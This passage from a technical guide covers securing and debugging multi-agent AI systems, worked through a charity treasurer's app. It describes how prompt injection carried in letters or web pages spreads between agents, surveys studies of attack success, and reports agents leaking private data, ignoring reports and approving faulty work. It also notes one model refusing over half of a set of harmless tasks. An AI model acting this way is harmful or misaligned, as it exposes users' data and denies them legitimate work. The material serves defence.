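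Her three reports all depend on the same accounts, so they suit a group of agents less well than they seem to. Suppose three agents each read the accounts and each has a 95% chance of getting the restricted total right. If their errors are independent, the total will be right in all three reports only about 86% of the time (0.95³). If one agent extracts the total and every report uses it, the chance is 95%. A mistake would then appear in all three reports, so comparing them would not reveal it, but the treasurer could catch it by checking one figure against the accounts.

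The system should therefore first have one agent put the figures that all three reports need on a single sheet, which the treasurer approves and the system then locks. One agent can then write the reports one after another. Three agents could write them at the same time without exchanging messages, but if each report takes four minutes, this would save her only eight minutes a year.

A larger charity with 300 grant letters might reasonably use several agents. Each worker could read a batch of letters and return the amount, the permitted purpose and the exact sentence that states it. The letters can be read separately, the workers change nothing, and a program can confirm that each quoted sentence appears in its letter. One agent should still assemble the sheet and write the reports, because two letters may describe the same grant differently, and a single agent should decide which description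 is right.

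## Limiting what each agent can read and do

If a charity's treasurer uses an agent to read 300 grant letters from outside the charity, any letter could contain an instruction meant for the agent. Researchers call text that an agent wrongly obeys in this way prompt injection. The harm it can do depends on what the agent can access.

Tailoring requires three kinds of access that are dangerous together. The system holds private data, such as the ledger, the donors' addresses and the treasurer's user profile. It reads outside material, including letters, emails and web pages. It can also act, by changing the app or sending a report. An instruction injected through the outside material could cause the system to send the private data to a stranger.

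An ordinary program performs only the actions in its code, so a developer can work out in advance what access it needs. An agent chooses its actions as it reads. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how to restrict an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Tailoring makes this harder because permissions that suit the treasurer would reveal too much to a volunteer who uses the same system to record receipts.

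### How an instruction passes from one agent to another

Suppose a charity has one agent that can only read letters and another that can open the ledger and send email. A letter contains a request for the charity's full accounts, worded as if it came from the treasurer. The first agent can't carry out the request, but it copies the words into its summary. Because the summary comes from inside the system, the second agent treats the request as part of its job and sends the accounts.

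Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the fact that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the problem with agents that run a household. A search agent with no control over the locks asked the other agents to unlock the front door, and the agent in charge of the lock did so. The search agent in this test was malicious, but a hostile web page could make a harmless one send the same request.

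Checking the permissions of the agent that acts would not catch this, because the lock agent was allowed to open the door. *Conflux* (2026) therefore defines privilege escalation by who influenced the action. An action a in event e at time t is an escalation if

there is some u ∈ I(e, a) for which P_t(u, a) is false

Here I(e, a) is the set of people whose input influenced action a, and P_t(u, a) is true if person u may perform a at time t. Sending the accounts is an escalation because the letter's writer influenced that action and had no right to perform it.

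Applied strictly, the definition also rules out useful work. A genuine funder has no right to edit the ledger either, but the treasurer wants the amount in the funder's letter to reach it. She has to delegate this permission explicitly, for example by allowing amounts from letters to become proposed entries. *Conflux* requires such delegation to be narrow and recorded, but its results for the running system do not cover it.

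### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a large public competition in which people tried to make agents carry out 37 harmful behaviours. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5, but they found at least one working attack for 13 of the behaviours. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, they found at least one for each of the 37. A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

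Attacks succeed much more often in some work with documents. On legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injected text succeeded against GPT-5.4 58.1% of the time and against Claude Opus 4.6 9.5% of the time, with each model running in its own company's agent software. Attacks that changed the recipient of a confidential email and attacks that inserted damaging admissions into legal filings each succeeded up to 88.2% of the time. The treasurer's system would be exposed to both because it writes reports and sends them to named people.

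Whether an attack succeeds also depends on where the agent reads it. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks hidden in local documents never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded half the time against GLM-5. Attacks through a group chat succeeded against every model tested, including Opus 4.6, which had the lowest overall attack success rate at 10.7%.

A model may resist an attack and still do its job badly. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs, below the average of 19.6%, but the model's usefulness score fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack. Companies have since released newer models, so developers should treat all these rates as reasons to test rather than as predictions.

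To study attacks that pass between agents, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tried 50 versions of each of 14 kinds of attack, then added four defences separately and together.

| Defence | Attacks through user input | Through documents and tools | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
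| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The rates in the first row are close to a worst case because Paul and Nandy rewrote attacks that failed and reported the highest rate among three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). The rates in the final row may be too low because they did not let attackers adapt to the defences. They report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the rates in the table average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each group.

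The large effect of signatures is surprising, because a signature proves which agent sent a message but not that the content is safe. An agent that copies an instruction from a hostile letter will sign the copy like any other message. The record of origin could help if the receiving agent treats anything derived from a letter differently from a request by the treasurer. It is also odd that checking every message made no difference to attacks between agents.

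The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, which few users would notice. False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. The message check wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text, so if that rate applies independently to each of 15 messages, about 29% of harmless jobs would trigger at least one alarm.

### Leaks that the final output does not show

Private facts can spread between agents without any attack. An orchestrator that assigns a worker agent to write to a donor may pass on the donor's whole record, including a note about an illness, when the worker needs only the donor's name and the amount of the gift. Even if the finished letter doesn't mention the illness, the note is now in the worker's context and in the trace.

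*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of private data in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the job requires three of them. Each of five models did each job once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The study counted a leak whenever a field outside the permitted set appeared in the final output, a message between the agents or their shared memory.

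| Where at least one private field leaked | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Using two agents reduced leaks of private data in the final output but increased leaks across the whole system. In 41.7% of all runs, a private field leaked internally while the output contained no leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an output check would miss, but it also counts runs with no leaks in the total. Of the runs that leaked anywhere, the check would miss about 61%.

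Attacks had little effect on how often these internal leaks occurred. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. Leak rates varied more between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. All five models are now old. Another language model detected most of the leaks, though a human expert agreed with 94 of the 100 detections in a sample.

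Information in messages between agents can cause harm even if no outsider sees those messages, depending on who can read the traces and what the next agent does with the information. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a workflow in which one agent relayed a person's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. Restricted information reached someone who was not entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs, across all ten models. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. The relay passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures the specialist made to it.

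Ma and colleagues fixed the workflow by attaching the person's permissions to the request, so that the specialist could retrieve only what that person was allowed to see. None of the next 20 runs leaked, and all 20 still answered the question. They tested only one model, and a system that leaked 14% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 20 runs without a leak. Even so, the fix takes little effort, and a developer can apply it without changing the model.

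Filtering the final output does not reduce internal leaks, which occur in the agents' messages and memory. In a smaller set of *AgentLeak* scenarios without attacks, such a filter cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Asking the agents to respect privacy reduced internal leaks only to 29%. In a separate trial of 120 scenarios, removing unneeded fields from messages and memory reduced them from 31.5% to 2.4%, though the agents completed slightly fewer jobs.

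### What the defences cost

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its part of the job requires. It limits the damage from a successful injection but doesn't prevent the injection, which is why restricting tools in Paul and Nandy's system left the injection rate between agents at 31%. The restriction has to apply to delegated work too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that analyses a document should not inherit permission to write to the user's mailbox from the agent that assigned the work. Least privilege takes extra setup, and some jobs will stop because the developer forgot a permission they need.

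A stronger measure is to separate the agent that reads outside text from the one that acts. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this on an email assistant using gpt-5-mini. Of 22,899 attacks on a single agent that could both read and send email, 649 succeeded. They repeated those 649 against two agents, a reader that could only write summaries and an actor that received the summaries and could send email. Two attacks succeeded, and none did when the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields. With the fixed fields but only a single agent, 92 of the 649 succeeded.

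These results probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because they had worked once, and some might have failed against the original agent on a second try. Injected text still reached 63.7% of the summaries, so an attack written to survive summarising could do better. Cheng and Tsao, who work for a security company, did not test such attacks or measure how well the separated agents did their ordinary work.

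A fixed field can still carry an injected instruction if it can hold a sentence. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) prevent this by letting the agent that reads untrusted text return only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a list the developer has written. In their shopping example, this agent scores each product review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. A separate shopping agent sees the median scores instead of the reviews. None of the attacks they tried succeeded against this design, while attack success rates without it ranged from 31.7% to 98.9%.

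How much performance an agent loses depends on how much of the meaning fits into typed fields. Agents did no worse at shopping and arranging meetings, but they did worse at fixing software faults, because the agent needed the explanation in the bug report and received only categories, file numbers and line numbers. Typed fields can also carry false information. A hostile letter could lead the agent reading it to report a grant of £20,000 instead of £2,000, even though the letter could not be used to pass another agent an instruction to send the ledger.

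Another approach fixes the plan in advance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design in which a planner lists the necessary tool calls before the system reads any outside text, and a monitor blocks every other call. The monitor may also remove tools once an agent has read something untrusted. Text in a letter could not make the agent send an unplanned email, but the agent also could not follow a genuine reference in the letter to an amended budget on the funder's website. The paper also notes that attackers who adapted their methods beat 12 recent defences, including one that marks untrusted text so that the model will ignore instructions in it. This is a good reason to prefer limits that work even when the model is deceived.

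CaMeL, a design of this kind, keeps outside text away from the part of the system that plans tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measures how well groups of agents do ordinary work under CaMeL. The table compares CaMeL's drawbacks with those of typed fields and of removing private facts from messages.

| Defence | Task and model | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | Online shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% |
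| Typed fields | Arranging meetings, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Typed fields | Fixing software faults, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| CaMeL for several agents | MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| CaMeL for several agents | MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| CaMeL for several agents | AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Removing private facts | *AgentLeak* scenarios | 78.6% | 73.9% |

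Better models lose less performance under CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% on the 45 MultiAgentDojo tasks it did not refuse, though it refused more than half of the harmless tasks in the set. A developer who gave up on CaMeL with an older model has reason to test it again with a newer one.

Running an agent in isolation protects the computer as well as the data. The agent works in a container, a closed environment with copies of the files it needs and no access to anything else unless the developer allows it. An agent that edits the treasurer's app can run the app there on made-up expenses. But without a network connection the agent can't look up documentation online, and made-up expenses may not reproduce a fault that appears only with the real accounts.

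Permissions should also expire. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes that an agent which starts another can pass on only part of its own access, and that the new agent's access ends no later than the first agent's. Revoking the first agent's permission would also revoke everything it had passed on. Otherwise, a worker can keep running after its orchestrator has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that revoking a permission must interrupt a job already under way, since an agent that checks its permissions only at the start could continue for hours. However, short permissions may expire partway through a long job and leave a report half written.

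### Giving each agent an identity

If every agent logs in as the treasurer, the records will show that she read the donor list and sent the file, whichever agent did it. The charity also can't block one faulty agent without locking her out. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and a record of whose authority it is using. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets the demanding standard that the system should be able to trace the authority at every hand-off to a person who granted it. It also warns that a thief can steal a token, the digital pass a program presents to gain access, and use it from somewhere else.

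NIST has two relevant efforts, both from February 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), covers identity, security and how agents work with other systems. The draft by Booth and colleagues proposes a practical demonstration using existing standards:

| Standard | What it could do for agents |
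|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data in a consistent way |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that grant limited access, and is MCP's main method of authorization |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms the identity of an agent's user and conveys consent |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running software its own cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems |
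| Next Generation Access Control | Sets detailed rules for access, including delegation |

The draft is a request for comments, so a developer can't yet claim to comply with it. NIST would begin with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so the initial work wouldn't cover a funder's agent that contacts the charity's. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November.

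Giving an agent an identity makes it possible to limit the agent, find out what it did and shut it off, but none of these standards would stop a prompt injection. An agent can prove its identity, present a valid token and still send the wrong file because it followed instructions in a letter.

### Permissions for the treasurer's system

The treasurer's system can do its work without giving any agent more than one of the main kinds of access:

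| Part of the system | Read the ledger | Read letters and the web | Edit the app | Send the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | No | No | No | No |
| Letter reader | No | Yes, but returns only typed fields | No | No |
| Accounts agent | Yes, and may propose entries | No | No | No |
| Report writer | No, only the approved figures for that reader | No | No | No |
| App editor | No, only sample expenses | No | Yes, on a copy | No |
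| Sending program | No | No | No | Yes, an approved file to a listed address |

Once the treasurer has approved a file, an ordinary program rather than an agent sends it to one of three addresses, because this step requires no judgement.

No agent should combine access to the ledger, exposure to outside text and any way to send information out. Fetching a web page counts as sending, because the address an agent requests can carry data to the site's owner. The accounts agent should therefore have no web access, even to look up an exchange rate. The developer should also keep outside text away from the app editor. The finished app can open the ledger by itself, so hostile code in it could leak the accounts without any agent being involved.

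Checking the table one row at a time can miss agents that are unsafe together. If the letter reader could send free text to the accounts agent, and the accounts agent could write emails, the two together would have the forbidden combination, though neither would have it alone. A developer can find these combinations by drawing an arrow wherever free text passes between agents, then checking whether any route leads from a letter to the ledger and back out of the system. The design blocks such routes with typed fields on the way in and the fixed list of addresses on the way out.

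This affects the earlier plan for the 300 grant letters, because each worker quotes a sentence of free text written by an outsider. The system can store the quote under a reference number and show it to the treasurer, but should never put it in the accounts agent's context. When two letters describe one grant differently, an agent with no access to the ledger can compare them and return a choice from a fixed list. The quote will match the letter even if the letter is forged, so the treasurer should also check that the money has reached the bank.

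## Finding and fixing coordination failures

Agents can produce the wrong result even when they have the right permissions and receive no hostile messages. A coordination failure is a failure in how agents divide a job, communicate or combine their work, when each agent could have done its own part. A developer has to find where in the trace the failure began in order to fix it.

### The main kinds of failure

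Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. With the help of expert annotators, they studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 failure modes in three groups, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The annotators' agreement had a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers also built a language-model annotator to label traces in bulk.

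| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes | Example from the treasurer's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task or the role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | The coding agent adds a confirmation box, then keeps rewriting it because nobody defined "finished" |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, failing to ask, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against its own reasoning | The tester reports that bulk deletion skips the box, and the coding agent ignores the report |
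| Verification and ending | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | The reviewer sees the box appear but never tests whether "cancel" keeps the expense |

Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, and withholding information made up less than 1%. The second figure may be too low, because withholding is hard to detect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that when an agent doesn't send a message it should have sent, the log may show no sign of the failure.

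The shares measure how often each failure appeared, not how often it caused the task to fail. They also come from older models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification showed the largest gap. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some gap is inevitable, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has by definition checked it badly. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) also used the labels with small open models such as GPT-OSS-20B. Neither paper covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a developer can use the 14 failure modes as a checklist but shouldn't expect the same shares.

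In the systems behind MAST, the agents also share an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), when each agent holds its own context, repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets do not arise in the same way, but agents' failures to ask for clarification and distortions of a task's scope get worse. A charity's agent negotiating with a funder's agent would be in this situation, because neither could see the other's files.

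### Errors that a group fails to correct

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance and coding, and built a taxonomy of failures from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. For comparison, a model that was not told the outcomes labelled the errors in 500 successful debates and found at least one in 91.2% of them.

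| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Agents in successful debates therefore reasoned badly as often as agents in failed debates, but corrected more of their mistakes. The last row is partly circular, because when a debate ends with a wrong answer, the agents have usually left a mistake uncorrected. Early agreement is more useful to a developer because it occurs while there is still time to act.

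Errors of agreement increased in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. If most agents started with a wrong answer, the group corrected it only about a third of the time. Agents in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates, and the group overruled them in 13.5%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the same problem in one prediction-market question, where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority estimate.

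Pitre and colleagues also trained a model to predict three errors one round before they began. Its only inputs were the agents' stated confidence and patterns in their answers, such as how often they disagreed or changed their answers. For early agreement, 60% of the model's warnings were correct, and it detected 69% of cases. It was best at predicting when a group would fail to recover after an agent answered "unknown", with 88% of warnings correct and 74% of cases detected. A simple rule that gave a warning whenever the agents were split detected 97% of early agreements, but more than half of its warnings were false.

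The researchers trained and tested these warnings on 304 debates but did not test whether acting on a warning leads to better answers. Their agents were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the debates included few agents that work through shared files. It is therefore unknown whether the warnings would work for agents editing the treasurer's app.

### When an agent misjudges what another knows

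Ishfaq and Melo searched the MAST traces for cases in which one agent failed to account for what another knew, believed or needed. In one, a supervisor agent supplied account passwords when the agent handling Spotify needed an access token. In another, a coding agent wrote hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number of hours, and a tester checked the schedule without first checking the format.

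Of the 242 misalignment traces examined, 39 (16%) could be turned into a clear question about what one agent knew and what the other should have done. The rest included traces with several plausible explanations and traces that showed no other agent with an identifiable role, belief or intention. The 16% is not an estimate of how often agents misjudge one another, because a trace counted only if it contained enough evidence to write a question and an answer. Of the 39, 28 came from GPT-4o in a single framework, MetaGPT.

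Ishfaq and Melo then tried to train a small model on the 39 questions. The training barely altered the model, which answered the same two of 28 test questions as before, so the experiment cannot show whether agents could learn this skill. Until somebody shows they can, developers should have the sending agent state whatever the receiving agent needs and cannot see.

### A failure in the treasurer's app

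Suppose the treasurer asks for a screen showing how much is left for rent after setting aside restricted grants. The agents work on sample accounts with a balance of £18,000, made up of £13,000 in restricted grants, a £3,000 grant that the charity may spend on anything, and £2,000 in donations. The screen should show £5,000.

| Step | What happens | How an agent could have prevented or caught the error |
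|---|---|---|
| 1 | The treasurer asks for the balance after restricted grants | Her request is clear |
| 2 | The planning agent means restricted grants but assigns a screen for "the balance after grants" | Copy her exact words into the assignment |
| 3 | The coding agent reads this as all grants and subtracts £16,000 | Ask which grants, since the accounts mark some as restricted |
| 4 | The coding agent reports that the screen subtracts all grants | The planning agent could compare the report with the request |
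| 5 | The reviewer sees that the screen loads and approves it | Compare the figure with a known answer |
| 6 | The treasurer receives a screen that shows £2,000 for the sample accounts | None, because the agents have finished |

The first error was at step 2, where the planning agent left out the word that made the request clear. The last chance to catch it was at step 5, but the reviewer's instructions were only to check that the screen loaded, not that it showed the right amount.

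To repair this run, the developer restores "restricted" in the assignment and reruns the job from step 2. To prevent similar failures, the system should write a short specification before coding begins: "Subtract only grants marked restricted. For the sample accounts, the answer is £5,000." The treasurer approves it before it goes to the coding agent and the reviewer, because both agents would follow a mistake in it and agree with each other.

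Under MAST, this trace could receive labels for failing to ask for clarification at step 3, ignoring another agent's input at step 4 and incomplete verification at step 5, but none of these labels marks the step where the problem began.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Researchers call this task failure attribution. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would reverse the failure or, if no single correction would, the step whose correction would help most. In the treasurer's trace, correcting any one of steps 2, 3 and 5 could have prevented the failure, so the decisive error is step 2.

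A developer can check whether a step caused a failure by correcting that step, letting the agents redo everything after it, and seeing whether the result is right. Because agents behave differently from run to run, one success proves little. If the screen is right in nine of ten reruns with a corrected assignment at step 2, and in one of ten with the original, that is strong evidence that step 2 caused the failure.

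The last visible error often misleads developers about the cause of a failure, because agents near the end of a job inherit earlier mistakes. If a developer blames only the reviewer and gives it better tests, it will send the screen back, but the planning agent will keep writing vague assignments and the treasurer will pay for the rework. An obvious early mistake can also mislead, because later agents may be able to correct it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an incomplete search, which a later agent can repeat. If an agent instead invents the missing fact, later agents may build on it without noticing.

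Adding a later check may prevent more failures than repairing the decisive error, where this failure started. For example, a reviewer that checks the amount would catch both this misunderstanding and an arithmetic mistake by the coding agent.

Automatic methods for identifying the step that caused a failure are still unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that on Who&When, a benchmark of failed traces, leading methods found the right step about 15% of the time in ten-step traces, compared with 10% for choosing a step at random. In traces of nearly 100 steps, the methods were almost never right.

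The DCFA method first has a model list every suspicious step. The model then links two steps if the earlier one appears necessary and sufficient for the later one. Finally, it follows these links forwards and backwards from the most suspicious step and estimates how the outcome would have changed if the system had corrected the trace up to each step. Across six models, DCFA improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods.

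DCFA estimates these outcomes instead of rerunning the agents, and it leaves the later steps unchanged even though a corrected message might have changed them. It also uses the correct final answer, which a developer investigating a live failure may not have. A sensible compromise is to use a model to pick out three or four suspect steps, then rerun the job from each. An agent's own explanation of its mistake is weaker evidence because, as Reid and colleagues warn, it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

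### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The largest measured improvement came from giving agents better evidence. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for questions that required several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. In the treasurer's app, the coding agent could similarly read the sample accounts and the definition of a restricted grant instead of guessing.

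Good evidence also supports using fewer agents, mainly because extra ones often add little. Increasing a debate from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the group suppressed correct minority answers more often. The comparisons between one agent and several also showed that coordination adds overhead. In the treasurer's trace, a single agent that read her request and wrote the code would have removed the hand-off where "restricted" disappeared. It could still have misread the request, so the test for £5,000 would remain useful.

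The evidence that clearer roles reduce failures is mixed. Ishfaq and Melo cite earlier work in which written role descriptions and procedures reduced design failures, but note that misalignment between agents persisted. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied. This fits the treasurer's example, where each agent knew its role and the problem was the content of the assignment.

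A shared written specification addresses that content directly, but little direct evidence supports it. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed checks that compare each hand-off with the original requirements, look for missing fields and confirm that names stay consistent between agents. The paper matches these checks to MAST failures in principle, which it calls conceptual coverage, but this does not show that the checks prevent the failures in practice. For the treasurer, such a check could reject an assignment that mentions "grants" without specifying which ones, but only if someone had first written that distinction into the requirements.

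Requiring agents to ask questions also looks promising. Reid and colleagues cite studies in which instructing a model to seek clarification helped. Instructions that included asking questions also helped pairs of agents with Sun and colleagues' divided puzzles, though that result does not isolate the effect of asking. The rule could require a question only when two readings of an assignment would produce different amounts on the screen, because asking about everything would slow the work and annoy the treasurer.

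Stopping rules need to specify what counts as finished. A limit on rounds or spending will end a loop, but it may also end a job before anyone has checked it. Agreement is a poor sign that a job is finished, because agents often agreed too early in the failed debates. Confidence is also a poor sign, because Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident even when they were wrong. The treasurer's agents should stop when the screen passes the agreed tests. If they reach the spending limit first, they should report the job as unfinished.

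For a small system like the treasurer's, the best order is to remove unnecessary agents first, then give the remaining ones the relevant records, then add a specification with at least one worked answer. Longer role descriptions can wait until a trace shows that an agent misunderstood its role.

### Testing the agents in stages

A developer should look for coordination failures before the treasurer depends on the system. Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, recommend testing in four stages, each with greater exposure to real consequences than the last. Their report advises organisations that control all their agents, and does not measure how many failures the stages prevent.

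| Stage | What the developer could do for the treasurer's app |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Give the agents vague assignments many times and count how often the coding agent asks which grants are meant |
| Sandbox | Run the whole system on a copy of the app, with one agent deliberately making mistakes, and see whether the reviewer notices |
| Pilot | Let the treasurer use the new screen while she continues to calculate the rent money herself |
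| Full use with monitoring | Watch for known failures, and give her an easy way to report new ones |

At each stage, the developer should compare the group with a single agent on the same tasks. If the single agent does equally well, removing the others is usually the simplest repair. A developer who uses a language model to search the traces for misunderstandings should first check the model's labels against a person's, and check again after changing the agents or the task.

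The tests need many runs, because a failure may occur only occasionally, and they need varied wording. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A communications agent takes this to mean fixed and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. A test that always used the word "repaired" would not have exposed the problem. The words "grants" and "available" carry a similar risk in the treasurer's accounts.

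Simulations leave out much of what happens in real use, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the agents misread 2% of simulated assignments and the developer chooses a factor of three, the charity should plan for 6% in real use. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and it should be larger when the simulation is less realistic.

A successful pilot can also give false reassurance, because people supervise it more closely than they will the finished system. If the treasurer corrected three wrong totals during the pilot, the developer should count three agent failures, even though no wrong payment followed.

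## Testing and releasing a version made for one user

A software company can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and those customers report the faults its tests missed. A version made for one user has neither advantage. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses of a feature and 10,000 people use that feature once a day, about ten of them will encounter the fault on the first day. A treasurer who is the only user would encounter it about once every 2.7 years. She also can't read the code, so she has to judge the new version by what it does.

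### How Aladdin tests a requested change

Wang and colleagues propose that an app's maker compile a separate build for each user who asks for a change. Their testing tool, Aladdin, takes the user's request and the changed Android app, then works through the app's screens as a person would, using GPT-5 to make the judgements.

Aladdin first has to find the right screen. The model reads the elements on the current screen and decides whether one of them starts the requested feature. If none does, it names up to three controls worth trying and scores each from 0.2 (irrelevant) to 1 (the label matches the request). A route through the app gets the geometric mean of its scores:

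Γ = (γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_d)^(1/d)

Here γ is the score of one control and d is the number of controls on the route. In one example, a user of a notes app wants its menus in Bengali. The route through "Settings" and "Appearance" scores √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.69. The route through "Settings", "App" and "Options" scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.50. Aladdin therefore backs out of the "App" menu, tries "Appearance" and finds the language setting.

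Next, Aladdin triggers the feature. It writes a short script that opens the language list, scrolls until Bengali appears and selects it. If the script refers to a button by the wrong name, Aladdin looks for the closest match on the screen and corrects the script.

Finally, it compares the app before and after the change. The model writes several checks, such as whether the app now lists Bengali as the chosen language and whether the headings have changed. For the treasurer's confirmation box, the second step would check that the box appears, and the third would check that "cancel" keeps the expense and "confirm" removes it.

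To test Aladdin, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 user comments from Google Play, kept 34 requests that could become working features, and matched them with six open-source apps. This produced 144 versions, of which 80 met the request and 64 did not. The paper's introduction gives 144 as the number of correct versions, but its tables list 80. Where an app already had the feature, the researchers counted the original app as a correct version. The faulty versions all installed and ran, and many were unfinished attempts by a coding agent.

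| | Aladdin passed | Aladdin rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct versions | 65 | 15 |
| 64 faulty versions | 7 | 57 |

In this paper, a false positive is a faulty version that Aladdin passes. Aladdin passed 81.2% of the correct versions. Of the 72 versions it passed, 65 were correct, a precision of about 90%. It rejected 57 of the 64 faulty versions, a specificity of 89.1%.

### How many faulty builds would get through

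The precision figure applies only when about 44% of builds are faulty, as in the test. A maker with a different fault rate should start from the 7 in 64 faulty versions that passed. For 1,000 builds:

| Builds with a fault | Faulty builds passed | Correct builds rejected | Share of passed builds with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 178 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 22 | 150 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 55 | 94 | 11.9% |

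The likely fault rate depends on how many changes a program has already had. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents completed an average of 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time. When each request built on the agent's own earlier work, the rate fell to between 66% and 84%, depending on the model.

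The estimate is also imprecise because the test included only 64 faulty versions. Aladdin could plausibly let through anywhere from 5% to 21% of faulty versions. If 20% of all versions were faulty, 11 to 42 faulty ones would get through for every 1,000 versions built.

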